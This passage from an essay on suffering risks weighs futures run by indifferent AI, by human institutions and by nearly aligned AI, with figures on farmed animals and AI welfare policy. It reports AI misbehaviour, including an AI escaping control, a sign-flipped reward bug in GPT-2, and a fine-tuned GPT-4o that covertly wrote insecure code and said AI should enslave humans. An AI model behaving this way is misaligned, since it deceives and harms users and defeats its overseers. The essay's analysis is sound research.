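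The sentient share would probably be higher if the AI's goal were a complicated computation, such as an elaborate thought process. The AI would have to keep that computation running, whereas it could leave a paperclip alone once it was made. Tomasik treats this as the main exception to his picture of mechanical factories.

### Simulations and mind crime

Mind crime is harm to sentient beings inside a simulation or other computation, and an indifferent AI could commit it in the course of ordinary research. Sotala and Gloor describe several ways this could happen. To study psychology and sociology, the AI could simulate people in enough detail to be conscious, put them in various situations and delete them afterwards. That would be most useful early on, while it still had to outwit human beings. Later it could rerun the evolution of life on Earth to learn how often intelligence arises, which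 would help it judge whether to expect rivals in space. If the simulated animals were sentient, they would go through the same hunger, disease and predation as the real ones. (An AI could also threaten to mistreat simulated minds as a form of extortion, but it would need someone to extort.)

An AI might not be able to learn what it wanted to know from simple models. Tomasik cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to work through every step. If brains and ecosystems are like this, the AI might have to run many detailed simulations. Tomasik accordingly estimates that there would be more suffering in a rogue AI's experiments than among its workers, though he admits his figures are made up.

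Physics limits how detailed the simulations could be. When Tomasik wrote, simulating the folding of a single protein took a supercomputer with vastly more atoms than the protein, and the simulation ran far more slowly than the real process. He doubts that any computer smaller than a planet could reproduce the planet's exact physics. If he is right, an AI with billions of planets could simulate at most billions of worlds in full detail, so it would have to leave things out. It might model most of a planet roughly and only the living cells in detail. It might also build real laboratories that copied the chemistry and temperature of other planets to see whether life emerged.

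A simulation might contain suffering even if it left out the molecules. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁷ operations per second for a human brain is far too low to simulate every molecule in it. At the same rate per neuron, a honeybee's brain would need about 10¹². If 10¹⁹ small animals were alive at any moment, as assumed earlier, and each had a brain the size of a bee's, simulating all their brains would take about 10³¹ operations per second. One planet-sized computer could run them more than 80 billion times faster than real time and simulate 500 million years in about two days. This calculation ignores the animals' bodies and surroundings, and it assumes that a model of neurons can be sentient. If it can, a shortage of matter would rule out only simulations much more detailed than suffering requires.

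The number of simulations needed would depend on how rare the event being studied is. To estimate the frequency of a rare event to within about 10%, a researcher needs to see it happen roughly a hundred times. If intelligence evolved on one living planet in a million, that would take a hundred million runs. A million planet-sized computers would finish these runs in about seven months, and the runs would contain a hundred million times as much animal life as Earth's history. If life were the rare step, most runs would stay lifeless and contain no suffering.

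An indifferent AI would still have reason to prefer coarse models because they need less computation. Tomasik notes that ecologists already use very coarse models of ecosystems with reasonable success. Tiny details might decide when a particular dictator dies without changing where a civilisation ends up, if geography, climate and resources matter more in the long run. Shortcuts can also save a lot of computation. Since 2020, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold has predicted the final shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold, and language models predict a good deal of what people write without simulating anyone's neurons.

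Coarse models may contain nobody who could suffer. For example, an equation can predict the number of rabbits in a field without simulating any individual rabbit. Mind crime is therefore most likely when an AI can answer a question only by simulating individual minds, and it is hard to say how many such questions there are.

The AI might also stop doing research. Once it knew how often civilisations arise, it would learn very little from another hundred million runs, while its factories might need some kind of workforce for billions of years. But Tomasik raises the possibility of an AI that never stops doing research. For instance, it might spend all its resources on physics to find out whether some button would achieve its goal astronomically better than anything else.

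### The AI's own satisfaction and frustration

The AI in charge might have experiences. Tomasik thinks it would be chauvinistic to say that a mind with vastly more general intelligence and agency than ours has no consciousness that matters morally. If it can feel satisfaction when its plans succeed, it can presumably feel distress when they fail. But it isn't obvious how to count such a mind. An AI spread across the galaxy could count as one individual, whose suffering would hardly affect the total, or as 10³⁶ human-sized minds if we count by computing power. In the second case, its moods might matter more than everything else in the galaxy combined.

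By Daswani and Leike's measure, a paperclip maximizer need not be permanently frustrated, even though it can never have enough paperclips. They measure happiness by how events compare with expectations, so if an AI predicted its own progress accurately, its happiness would average zero however far it was from its goal. Someone who cares about unfulfilled preferences might still think things were going badly for it, but an unfulfilled preference is not the same as suffering, which has to be felt.

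Some people think an AI's success could be good even if it shared none of our goals. In a 2018 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. He guessed, very tentatively, that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms could recover about 25% of the expected value that people would lose by building it, though he said more thought might move the figure down to zero or above 90%. His estimate is of value rather than suffering, and he considered an AI's preferences far more important than its experiences.

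One of his examples would involve a great deal of suffering if simulated animals are sentient. He imagined developers who simulate the Earth, restart the simulation until evolution produces a civilisation, and then give that civilisation control of the real world. He called the strategy implausible and used it only to make a point. The civilisation might be kind, but producing it would mean simulating hundreds of millions of years of animal life, perhaps many times.

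*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later post that quotes Christiano, examines the claim that aligned AIs are more likely than unaligned ones to be conscious or to have moral value. Its author suspects that this intuition often comes from the stock image of a paperclip maximizer with alien or random preferences, and cites a Twitter poll as a sign of the image's influence. The poll is no evidence about which AIs would be conscious, but the criticism of the stock image is reasonable because developers train today's AI systems largely on human writing. A system that escaped control might therefore keep some human-like interests and still not care about suffering.

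Such an AI might want stories, games or company, and could create minds because it liked having them around. Efficiency favours simple machinery only when the AI is producing something. If most minds would exist because the AI wanted them to, arguments about efficient production would be little help in estimating how many there would be, and even less help in judging whether they would be happy.

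### Distress-like behaviour in current models

AI models already behave in ways that look like distress. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it included a welfare assessment in the model's safety documentation. The model consistently avoided harmful tasks and showed apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content. In simulated conversations, it tended to end harmful exchanges if testers gave it the option. That August, Anthropic let the model end persistently abusive conversations in its chat service.

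Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 described episodes in training in which the model worked out one answer to a maths problem but repeatedly wrote down another, while its written reasoning became confused and agitated. Researchers found internal activity associated with panic and frustration in some of these episodes. The behaviour somewhat resembles the unhappy case in Daswani and Leike's mathematics, in which a program acts against its own best estimate.

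None of this shows that the models suffer. They learned from human writing, which is full of people expressing distress, so they could produce such expressions whether or not they felt anything. Developers then train them to act as a particular kind of assistant, which affects how they respond to abuse and what they report about themselves. The internal evidence is a little harder to explain away, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. But a network needs some way to represent panic to write about a frightened character in a novel, so activity in that part of the network doesn't show that the network is panicking.

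Calm behaviour is also poor evidence that AI workers aren't suffering. A developer could train a model to stop expressing distress, and it would then behave the same whether or not it still felt any. An AI indifferent to suffering would have a practical reason to train its workers this way, since complaints take up time and computing power.

### The sentient share and the suffering rate

Sentient minds could make up a tiny share of this future. Most of the matter might go into solar collectors, computers and simple machines, with sentient minds used only for a little research and supervision. But the expected share may be much larger than the typical one. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the share is 10⁻¹¹ and a 1% chance that it is 1%, which could happen if adaptive work needs sentient workers or the AI wants sentient company. The expected share is then about 10⁻⁴, ten million times the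 typical value. These probabilities are invented, but even a small chance of a large share would account for most of the expected suffering.

There is less reason to expect a low suffering rate. Someone in a human society who notices that workers are in pain may object, even if doing so hurts their own interests. An indifferent AI would remove pain if it interfered with the work, and keep or add pain if it helped. Workers would have some protection, because a mind in constant agony would probably do its job badly. But a simulated animal that the AI uses to study evolution would have none, since it provides the same data however much it suffers.

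## A future run by cooperative human institutions

Most people mind at least a little when others suffer, which is the main reason to expect a lower suffering rate under human institutions than under an indifferent AI. Tomasik guesses, for example, that scientific experiments would cause a quarter less suffering in a future shaped by human values, much as people today try to make animal research less painful. But people would also want far more minds than a paperclip maximizer needs, so total suffering could be larger even at a lower rate.

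### What a small concern can change

Suppose a factory can use either of two digital workers. One suffers and costs 100 a year to run, and the other feels no pain and costs 101. An indifferent AI would choose the cheaper worker. A society would choose the painless one if preventing the suffering were worth more than 1 to it. In general, a society would choose the humane design whenever

C(humane) − C(cruel) < w × H

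The left side is the extra cost, H is the amount of suffering the humane design prevents, and w is how much people would pay to prevent one unit of it. For an indifferent AI, w is zero, so it would use humane designs only where they cost no more than the alternatives.

The effect of a small w depends on the price of humane designs. If they cost no more than the alternatives in 50% of cases, up to 2% more in 45%, and much more in the remaining 5%, people willing to pay 2% extra would leave suffering in only 5% of cases, compared with 50% for the AI. Even this very weak concern would cut suffering by 90%. If humane designs instead cost up to 2% more in 5% of cases and much more in 45%, the same concern would cut suffering by only 10%. Both sets of prices are invented, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

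Bostrom estimated in 2003 that every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. Sotala and Gloor point out that a superintelligence with classical utilitarian goals might therefore build robots that suffered, if a painless design would take longer to develop. Its goals would count the suffering as bad, but outweighed by the happy lives that settling space sooner would add.

People who care a lot about suffering could bargain with those who care little. If they owned 1% of a civilisation's resources and humane designs required 0.5% more resources on average, they could cover the difference for everyone else and keep about half of their share. Bostrom and Carl Shulman described a similar compromise in a 2021 essay on sharing the world with digital minds. Some digital minds might turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do, so a strict utilitarian would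 want to give them everything. But if an enormously rich civilisation left 0.01% of its resources to humans, the utilitarian would lose almost nothing and the humans could still live in luxury.

A bargain protects those who take part in it and anyone they choose to speak for. Chickens can't negotiate, and digital workers could do so only if their owners let them. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Joshua Greene, who argues that morality evolved to help people cooperate within their group and fight outsiders. They also draw on Scott Alexander's essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off. For example, nearly everyone would gain if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has a reason to go first. Cooperative institutions would escape some of these traps because they can make and keep agreements, which existing institutions often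 can't do.

The ability to correct mistakes may matter more than kindness, because the future could be so long. If a civilisation lasted the 2.5 billion years that Newberry assumed for the Solar System, a cruel practice that nobody could ever end would cause 2.5 million times as much suffering as an equally cruel one abolished after a thousand years. Even very slow reform would prevent almost all of that suffering, as long as the reform lasts and people don't keep inventing new cruelties.

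These institutions would first have to notice the problem. Sotala and Gloor cite Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu on human "numbness to the suffering of great numbers" and our weak sense of responsibility for harm that many people cause together. Suffering inside a computer would be even easier to overlook than suffering inside a shed, since a digital worker might have no face and no way to cry out.

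Human institutions might also stop others from causing suffering. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence could prevent almost any outcome if it became a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government could also be a singleton, though they doubt one will form soon. A singleton could stop a sadist who owned a few planets from torturing anyone there, and it could in principle relieve the suffering of wild animals.

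Distance would make policing harder. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a report of cruelty on one side could take 100,000 years to reach a court on the other, and the court's order would take as long to come back. Enforcers would have to live near every settlement, or the founders would have to build the rules into the machines they sent out. Wrong rules would be just as hard to change from a distance.

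### More minds and more experience

Tomasik suggests that a human future would contain more computing, and more sentience, than one devoted to making paperclips, because happy lives have to be sustained after they are created and paperclips don't. He also expects human goals to require a wider variety of intelligent workers, because people want many more kinds of things. In made-up units, he puts the suffering of subroutines at 30 in a human-inspired future and 20 under a rogue AI, even though he allows for kinder designs in the human one.

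Tomasik's largest entry for any human activity, 100 units, is for simulations people would run for their own sake. Some might be violent games with conscious monsters. In others the suffering might be incidental, as when a spider eats insects on the ceiling during a simulated party. He doesn't think most of these simulations would contain intense suffering. He chose a high number because people might run so many of them, whereas an AI with arbitrary goals would have less reason to run any for pleasure.

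Computer games could contain more sentient characters than players. Sotala and Gloor note that a player in a present-day game often kills thousands of opponents. If at any moment one person in a thousand were playing a game with a thousand sentient characters, there would be as many of these characters as people, and they might exist only for players to hurt them.

Video game characters need to behave convincingly, but they may not need to feel anything. If a simple program could produce the same scream, a studio would save computing power by using it. Language models already improvise dialogue for characters who are frightened or in pain. Sentient characters would be common only if convincing behaviour required sentience or if players insisted on characters that really feel. Some players might well do so, since people already pay more for authentic goods that they can't tell from copies.

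People might also take wildlife to other planets. A female cod lays millions of eggs, but in a stable population only about two of her young, on average, survive to breed. Most of the others die early, as do most of the young of many small animals. If the young can suffer, a planet full of wildlife could contain a great deal of suffering even if nobody there meant any harm.

Tomasik gives only 0.2 units to wild animals on Earth and other planets, and 3 to simulations of nature. The earlier assumption of 10¹⁹ small animals on Earth helps explain why real wildlife might matter so little. If each animal counts for a thousandth of a person, one Earth-like planet holds the equivalent of 10¹⁶ people, a billionth of the 10²⁵ digital minds that one star could support. Even if every animal counted as much as a person, the planet's wildlife would equal only a millionth of those minds.

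Wildlife would matter much more if digital sentience turned out to be impossible. Earth has about a billion wild animals per person on the same assumption. If each animal counts one thousandth as much as a person, they count as much as a million people for every actual person. If settlers kept this ratio in their habitats, wild animals could account for almost all of the suffering in their civilisation.

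### Contented and overworked emulations

Human institutions might run much of their economy on whole-brain emulations, since copying a brain is one way to build a capable worker without understanding how thought works. The economist Robin Hanson described such an economy in *The Age of Em* (2016), where emulations work most of the time but are generally happy. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive. He imagined a worker running at full speed on a steep treadmill, with its next break due in 49 years, when it would die.

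The two disagree about which workers would be the most profitable. Sotala and Gloor observe that Hanson's optimism depends on economic pressure and well-being coinciding. They might coincide, because an employer who can copy anyone could look for people who are very productive and also enjoy their work. But emulations would inherit human psychology, and Sotala and Gloor cite a research review by Roy Baumeister and colleagues which found that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones.

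Competition could magnify a small difference. Suppose anxious workers produced 1% more per round of investment than contented ones, and their owners reinvested everything. After 500 rounds, a firm that used anxious workers would be about 145 times the size of a rival that started equal but used contented workers. If contented workers were 1% more productive, the firm that used them would have the advantage instead.

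Cooperative institutions could stop this by agreeing to ban the anxious emulated workers, which would reduce output by about 1% per round. People have made similar agreements before, such as laws that limit working hours. But any settlement that refused to sign would grow faster than the rest, so to make the ban last, the others would need the power to enforce it as well as sympathy for the workers.

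### Would efficient technology end cruelty?

People might also stop causing suffering simply because it became inefficient. Ben West made this case in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* (2017), crediting it to an anonymous lunch companion. West had believed that a future with humans would probably be bad, largely because of factory farming, until the companion persuaded him otherwise.

One argument is that people are "generally not evil, just lazy", so they cause suffering only when it saves them trouble. The most efficient solutions don't seem to involve suffering, so better technology should lead people towards painless ones. People will also make a small effort to reduce suffering, and technology should reduce the effort needed. West points out that some consumers pay more for chocolate made without slave labour, while no comparable group seeks out chocolate made with it.

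As engines replaced working animals, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Hardly anyone bought a tractor out of concern for animals, but tractors ended more overwork and beatings than any campaign had. West expects the same of meat grown from cells, which could give people the taste they want without an animal that feels anything.

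Technology has also made cruelty more profitable. West himself notes that farmers once had to let chickens outside because the birds became ill without vitamin D. When scientists learned to make vitamins, farmers could keep chickens indoors for life, and antibiotics allowed them to pack the birds more densely. The cotton gin, patented in 1794, made cotton grown by enslaved people far more profitable. The number of people enslaved in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. These inventions made captives cheaper to keep or more profitable to own, whereas the tractor replaced draft animals.

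Readers of West's post suggested that suffering might be useful for motivating, punishing or experimenting on digital minds. One commenter said it might be connected with learning, which would weaken the claim that efficient solutions are painless. West thought such a connection would be surprising. Another reader said that simulating sentient inhabitants might be the easiest way to create a realistic historical world for role-play.

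Total suffering could also rise while the rate falls. If the population grew from 10¹⁰ people to 10²⁵ minds and the suffering rate fell a millionfold, there would still be a billion times as much suffering. West revised the post to say that he meant net suffering, which subtracts happiness. He had also assumed that steady improvement would eventually make the balance positive, but the balance could keep improving without ever rising above zero.

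Most of West's argument also applies to an indifferent AI, so it doesn't favor a human-run future over one run by such an AI. An AI that isn't cruel and wants to save resources fits the description "not evil, just lazy" even better than people do, and if the most efficient methods are painless, both futures benefit. The human future has an advantage only because people will make some extra effort to prevent suffering, so the comparison depends on how much effort they make and on whose behalf.

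### The record with farmed animals

A civilisation that can give everyone a good life won't necessarily do so. Bostrom argued in 2003 that any civilisation able to settle space on a large scale could probably make the lives in it worth living. Sotala and Gloor answered that 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food went to waste. Farmed animals are harder for cooperative institutions to protect than hungry people, because animals can't vote or bargain.

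People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The number rose by 1.85% in a year, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) reports an estimate that 74% of land livestock, or about 23 billion animals at any moment, live on factory farms, which confine large numbers of animals, usually in cramped conditions. This estimate is uncertain because it relies partly on a source that doesn't explain its methods clearly.

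Estimates for fish are even rougher. Our World in Data estimates 111 billion farmed fish, with a range of 39 to 216 billion. The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimates that 223 billion are alive at any moment, along with 230 billion farmed shrimps. It also forecasts that farmers could slaughter 5.9 trillion animals in 2033, up from about 1.6 trillion in 2023. Nearly all the growth would be in insects, and the forecast for insects alone ranges from 1.8 to 17.3 trillion. If insects feel nothing, most of this growth would add no suffering.

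A suffering rate for humans alone could be misleading, even if land animals are the only other beings considered. Suppose each of the 23 billion land animals on factory farms counts for a hundredth of a person and suffers severely half the time. Together they would experience the equivalent of 115 million human years of severe suffering every year. If the world's 8.2 billion people spent 1% of their time in severe suffering, they would add 82 million. These figures for weight and time are only illustrative, but they show that a society could treat its citizens well and still have most of its suffering among beings who aren't citizens.

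Reformers have won some better conditions for farmed animals, mainly hens. The European Union banned battery cages from 2012, though Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that it still allows larger "enriched" cages. Campaigners have also persuaded many companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Sarfas (2025), writing for the Humane League, reports that companies had met 92% of the promises due in 2024 or earlier. BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026) says that 48% of American laying hens now live without cages, up from 10% a decade ago, and that 11 states have banned the production or sale of eggs from caged hens.

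The 92% is a share of promises rather than hens, so it would overstate progress if the companies with the most hens were the slowest to act. Cage-free barns can also be crowded and unhealthy. Still, people paid more for eggs so that hens could have better lives, which is the kind of small effort West described.

Growth in the number of farmed animals can easily outweigh such reforms. The United States has roughly 300 million laying hens, so a rise of 38 percentage points in the cage-free share moved about 115 million of them out of cages over ten years. In 2024 alone, the number of land animals slaughtered worldwide rose by about 1.6 billion. Most of those animals are chickens that live for about six weeks, so the rise added roughly 180 million to the number alive at any moment, more than the American reforms moved out of cages in a decade.

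Meat grown from cells hasn't yet provided an easy way to end the suffering of farmed animals, and people have obstructed it. West imagined in 2017 that the movement against genetically modified food might turn against this meat too. Italy banned its sale in 2023, and Florida and Alabama did the same in 2024. Supporters of these bans wanted to protect farmers and traditional food. Governments didn't need to wish animals harm to block a kinder technology before it was cheap enough to compete.

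Factory farming shows that widespread sympathy for animals can coexist with rapid growth in the number of animals that suffer, even in democracies where campaigners are free to object. It is a poor basis for a forecast, however, because it has existed for less than a century and people may abandon it once they have a cheaper substitute.

### How institutions treat possible suffering in AI

Concern about AI welfare has grown quickly. In 2022, Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine after he publicly claimed that one of its chatbots had become sentient. The Center for Reducing Suffering contrasts this with a 2024 paper in which Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration is already a practical question for policy and research.

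In a 2022 list of proposals, Bostrom and Shulman suggested that developers save enough information about their AI systems to restore them later, so that a wiser society could make up for any mistreatment. They also wanted leading AI organisations to appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds. They thought that if an AI could give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent.

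Anthropic has since adopted a version of the idea of saving old models. After starting a research programme on model welfare in April 2025, it promised that November to keep the trained weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it is uncertain whether they have moral status. But the head of Microsoft's AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, argued in August 2025 that developers should avoid building AI that seems conscious, and called work on model welfare premature.

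Storing a model and letting it leave an abusive conversation both cost little compared with training it. We would expect developers who cared a little about AI suffering to take measures this cheap. We have no good test of what they would do if a humane design made a model noticeably slower or less useful. The measures are also voluntary, so developers could drop them.

Idaho barred AI from legal personhood in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient. The law can protect a being from cruelty without making it a legal person, as it does with dogs. A declaration that AI feels nothing would be a more serious obstacle to protection, because legislators would have to repeal it before they could write a law against AI suffering.

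Surveys suggest that the public is open to the idea that AI can be sentient but divided about what to do. The Sentience Institute found in 2023 that one in five American adults believed some AI systems were already sentient. Thirty-eight percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% supported a ban on creating it. Fernandez and colleagues also recommend against research that aims to create conscious AI. A ban that worked would prevent digital suffering altogether, but it might not stop people from creating sentient systems by accident.

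Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public in 2024. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%. In both groups, more people supported than opposed welfare protections for such systems, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. People treat farmed animals badly even though they say they favour protecting them, so weaker support for digital minds is a poor safeguard.

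In *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, Stewart describes a study he and Ronen Bar did of AI frameworks that governments have agreed on. These frameworks seldom mention animals, and when they do, it is usually as a resource for people or as part of an ecosystem. An AI that followed these rules exactly could still make factory farms larger and more efficient.

### Carrying present values into space

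AI that does what people want could still cause enormous suffering if people don't care about most of those who suffer. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Jonathan Leighton and David Veldran (2026) argue that aligning AI with present values would "risk preserving and amplifying our present moral blind spots" and could lock them in. Their examples include an AI that expands factory farming, spreads wildlife or creates digital minds that suffer as a by-product. They also describe an AI that causes suffering nobody chose, because it pursues a measure of success that ignores suffering.

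*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* lists these dangers without estimating how likely they are, so it gives no figure for the suffering rate. It is mainly about AI that carries out human values after humans have lost the power to change them, whereas cooperative institutions could still revise their values. A blind spot might last a few centuries if people keep that power, but it could last as long as the AI does if they hand it over too early.

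History gives some reason to expect moral blind spots. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* argues that societies have usually failed to recognise their own atrocities, and that it would be suspicious if atrocities had been universal until thirty years ago and then stopped. People have abolished slavery in law almost everywhere and given up public torture as entertainment, so large moral changes are possible, but they may not continue. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that past moral progress is not grounds for expecting people to converge on the right values.

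The sentient share in this future would probably be large. People want to live, have children and enjoy the company of others, and if they became digital or worked alongside emulations, much of the computing would go to minds that feel. But more than half of the world's countries now have birth rates too low to keep their populations stable, so the share could be small. A civilisation with a modest population and simple machines, whose people had no interest in simulated worlds, could leave most of its resources unused. Still, some groups would probably want to grow, and they would come to own most of the resources if nobody stopped them.

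The suffering rate should be lower than under an indifferent AI, but nobody knows by how much. Suppose human institutions used 10% of their computing for sentient minds, and the AI used an expected share of 10⁻⁴, as in the earlier example. If both futures had the same amount of computing and equally intense suffering, the human rate would have to be a thousand times lower for the totals to match. Tomasik guesses that the reduction for experiments would be a quarter, and the example with invented factory prices gave reductions from a tenth to tenfold. To achieve a thousandfold reduction, people would probably have to find out which of their machines can suffer, redesign them, and keep the political power to do so after the first machines had left for other stars.

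## A future run by an AI that almost shares human values

An AI with goals unrelated to human values would create human-like minds only where they helped with its work, but an AI that valued happy people would want as many of them as it could support. If it misunderstood happiness, it might make a great many of them miserable. For this reason, Tomasik (in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering) and Gloor suggest that suffering could be worst when alignment almost succeeds. Sotala and Gloor use Bostrom's term "flawed realization" for such an outcome, in which the AI's goal resembles human values in most respects but has a flaw that drastically changes the result.

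Tomasik compares the danger of a near miss to the Laffer curve, which plots tax revenue against the tax rate. A government collects nothing at a rate of 0%, and at 100% nobody has a reason to earn taxable income, so revenue peaks somewhere in between. Near misses would hardly ever happen if nobody did alignment research, because nobody would be aiming AI at human values, and they would never happen if researchers did the job perfectly. The risk is therefore highest in between. Tomasik's curve covers only near misses, so total suffering may not have the same shape.

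### A reversed sign

If an AI had a perfect measure of human values, V, it could score every possible future. Paradise might score 100, an empty universe 0 and universal torture −100. An AI that maximised V would choose paradise, but if an error made it maximise −V, it would choose torture. Tomasik calls this SignFlip. Most random errors in a complicated formula would turn it into nonsense, but this one keeps all the information about human values and reverses only how the AI uses it. A more accurate V would make the outcome worse, because the AI could more precisely identify the future humans would value least.

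Computers usually store the sign of a number in a single bit, which a cosmic ray can flip. Tomasik notes that error-correcting memory would fix this, and he worries slightly more about human mistakes, like the minus signs he used to lose in physics problems. People can reverse written instructions too. In 2016 a colleague asked Charles Delavan, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, about a suspicious email to the campaign's chairman. Delavan replied that it was "a legitimate email", and hackers got into the account. He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate", an error that did harm because it reversed his meaning instead of garbling it.

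In the earlier formula, a reversed AI would push the sentient share and the suffering rate towards one and the intensity as high as it could. The invented example of an indifferent AI had an expected sentient share of 10⁻⁴. If sentient minds in that future spent 0.1% of their time in severe suffering, only 10⁻⁷ of its capacity would go to severe suffering. A one-in-ten-million chance of SignFlip would add the same amount to the expected total, even if the suffering were no more intense.

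Tomasik makes a similar calculation about whether concern for suffering could backfire. If the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could hold, an AI that cared about suffering could at best remove that millionth, while an AI with that concern reversed would create the maximum. Giving an AI this concern would then do more harm than good if the chance of a reversal were above one in a million. Someone who wants paperclips has much less to fear from a reversal, since most futures would contain few paperclips anyway.

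Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that concern for suffering is harmful overall. Whether it is depends entirely on two unknown numbers, the default and the chance of a reversal. If the default were one part in a hundred, the same concern would be worth having even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reversal.

### A wrong definition of happiness

An AI could also pursue happiness sincerely and be wrong about what it is. Suppose it counts a mind as happy whenever the mind reports being happy. Suppose also that a mind that really is happy takes 100 units of computing, while one that always reports happiness, whatever it feels, takes 60. The AI would fill its galaxies with the second kind. Its definition might work well for everyone alive today, because people's reports and feelings usually match. But the AI would search every possible design for the one that passed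 the test with the least computing, and it would tend to find cases where the definition fails.

An AI trying to make as many happy minds as possible might make minds that feel nothing, which would waste the galaxies' resources without hurting anyone. Gloor worries that it could instead put the minds in conditions that don't reliably produce happiness, so that some suffer, or all suffer some of the time.

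An AI that learned its values from people might learn bad ones. Sotala and Gloor give the example of Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" sexual dreams, which they thought more important to prevent than the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to historical opinions like this one could treat suffering as a minor concern. It might even learn the human tendency to celebrate cruelty.

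### Simulated people who go mad

In a scenario Tomasik calls MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but the AI gives them slightly abnormal brains, so they suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. He expects much less suffering per mind than in SignFlip, because the AI would cause the suffering by accident.

An AI that wanted as many minds as possible would be more likely to cause such accidents. To save computing power, it might leave out sleep, a body or varied surroundings, and a mind modelled on a human one might break down without them. If the AI made all its people from one template, every copy would have the same weakness. Suppose 1% of the 10²⁵ minds around a star developed a disorder that kept them in severe suffering half the time. Together they would experience 5 × 10²² years of severe suffering every year, 50,000 times as much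 as the indifferent AI in the example above would cause with the same star.

An AI that cared about happiness and measured it correctly would presumably notice if some of the minds it created went mad, but it might still carry on creating them. Suppose a robust mind takes 100 units of resources and is always happy, which counts as +1. A flimsy mind takes 50 units and has a one in five chance of going mad, which counts as −1; otherwise it is happy and counts as +1. The 100 units needed for one robust mind could instead create two flimsy ones, worth 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = +1.2 on average. A classical utilitarian AI would therefore choose the flimsy minds, though someone with a downside-focused view would call the result a disaster.

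### A permanent rule that ignores some minds

Sotala and Gloor consider an AI that cares only about humans, or only about minds sufficiently similar to human ones. It would treat all other minds, including its own workers and any animals in its simulations, as an indifferent AI would. Gloor thinks it would probably create more of these neglected minds than an AI with random goals, because people value sentient life and the AI would act on their wishes. These minds could include the same kinds of simulated wildlife and game characters as a human-run future. A fixed rule about which minds matter would make their neglect permanent.

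A strict cut-off could also affect which minds the AI builds. If the rule protects only workers above a certain degree of human likeness, and protecting them costs money, the cheapest workers would often be those just below the cut-off.

People could try to prevent this by spreading concern for animals and digital minds before anyone builds such an AI. Tomasik warns that spreading this concern could make other near misses worse. Judging by neuron counts, the computing power needed to simulate one human might simulate 28 cows, so anyone who gives a cow more than a twenty-eighth of a human's moral weight would think a galaxy of badly made cows worse than a galaxy of badly made humans.

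Compassion sometimes backfires like this without any AI. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free, so trappers catch animals to sell for release. The trappers often keep the animals in appalling conditions and may catch them again afterwards. Tomasik still presumes that human concern for animals prevents more suffering today than it causes.

### Two experiments with language models

OpenAI reversed the sign of a reward by accident in 2019, as OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes. Its researchers were training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters (adjustable numbers), to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People looked at four continuations at a time and chose the best. About 5,000 of these choices were enough to train a second program to predict what people would like, and GPT-2 then learned to write text that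 the second program rated highly. To stop it from drifting into gibberish, the researchers subtracted a penalty:

score = r − βD

Here r is the predicted rating, D measures how far the model's writing has moved from the original GPT-2's, and β sets the size of the penalty. When training went as planned, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

Then a change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model in effect maximised −r − βD, which meant producing the worst-rated text that still read like ordinary English. Raters had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when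 training had finished. OpenAI suggested that the raters should have had something like Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any of them stop the process.

This accident shows that a reversed objective can produce competent, consistently bad behaviour in a real system. The model could aim for the bottom of the scale because people had taught it what belonged there. But the worst GPT-2 could do was write offensive text, and it had no long-range plans and no way to resist correction. The accident is also weak evidence of how often such a bug would get past developers who test a system repeatedly before giving it any power.

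A later experiment tested whether training a model to do one bad thing would change its behaviour elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a far more capable OpenAI model, on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, and the retrained one did so more than 80% of the time. The retrained model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. The retrained model said that AI should enslave humans, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice.

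Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the examples presented it as material for teaching security. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the change. A plausible explanation is that the model learned something about the assistant's character from examples in which the assistant secretly harmed the user, though the experiment doesn't prove this.

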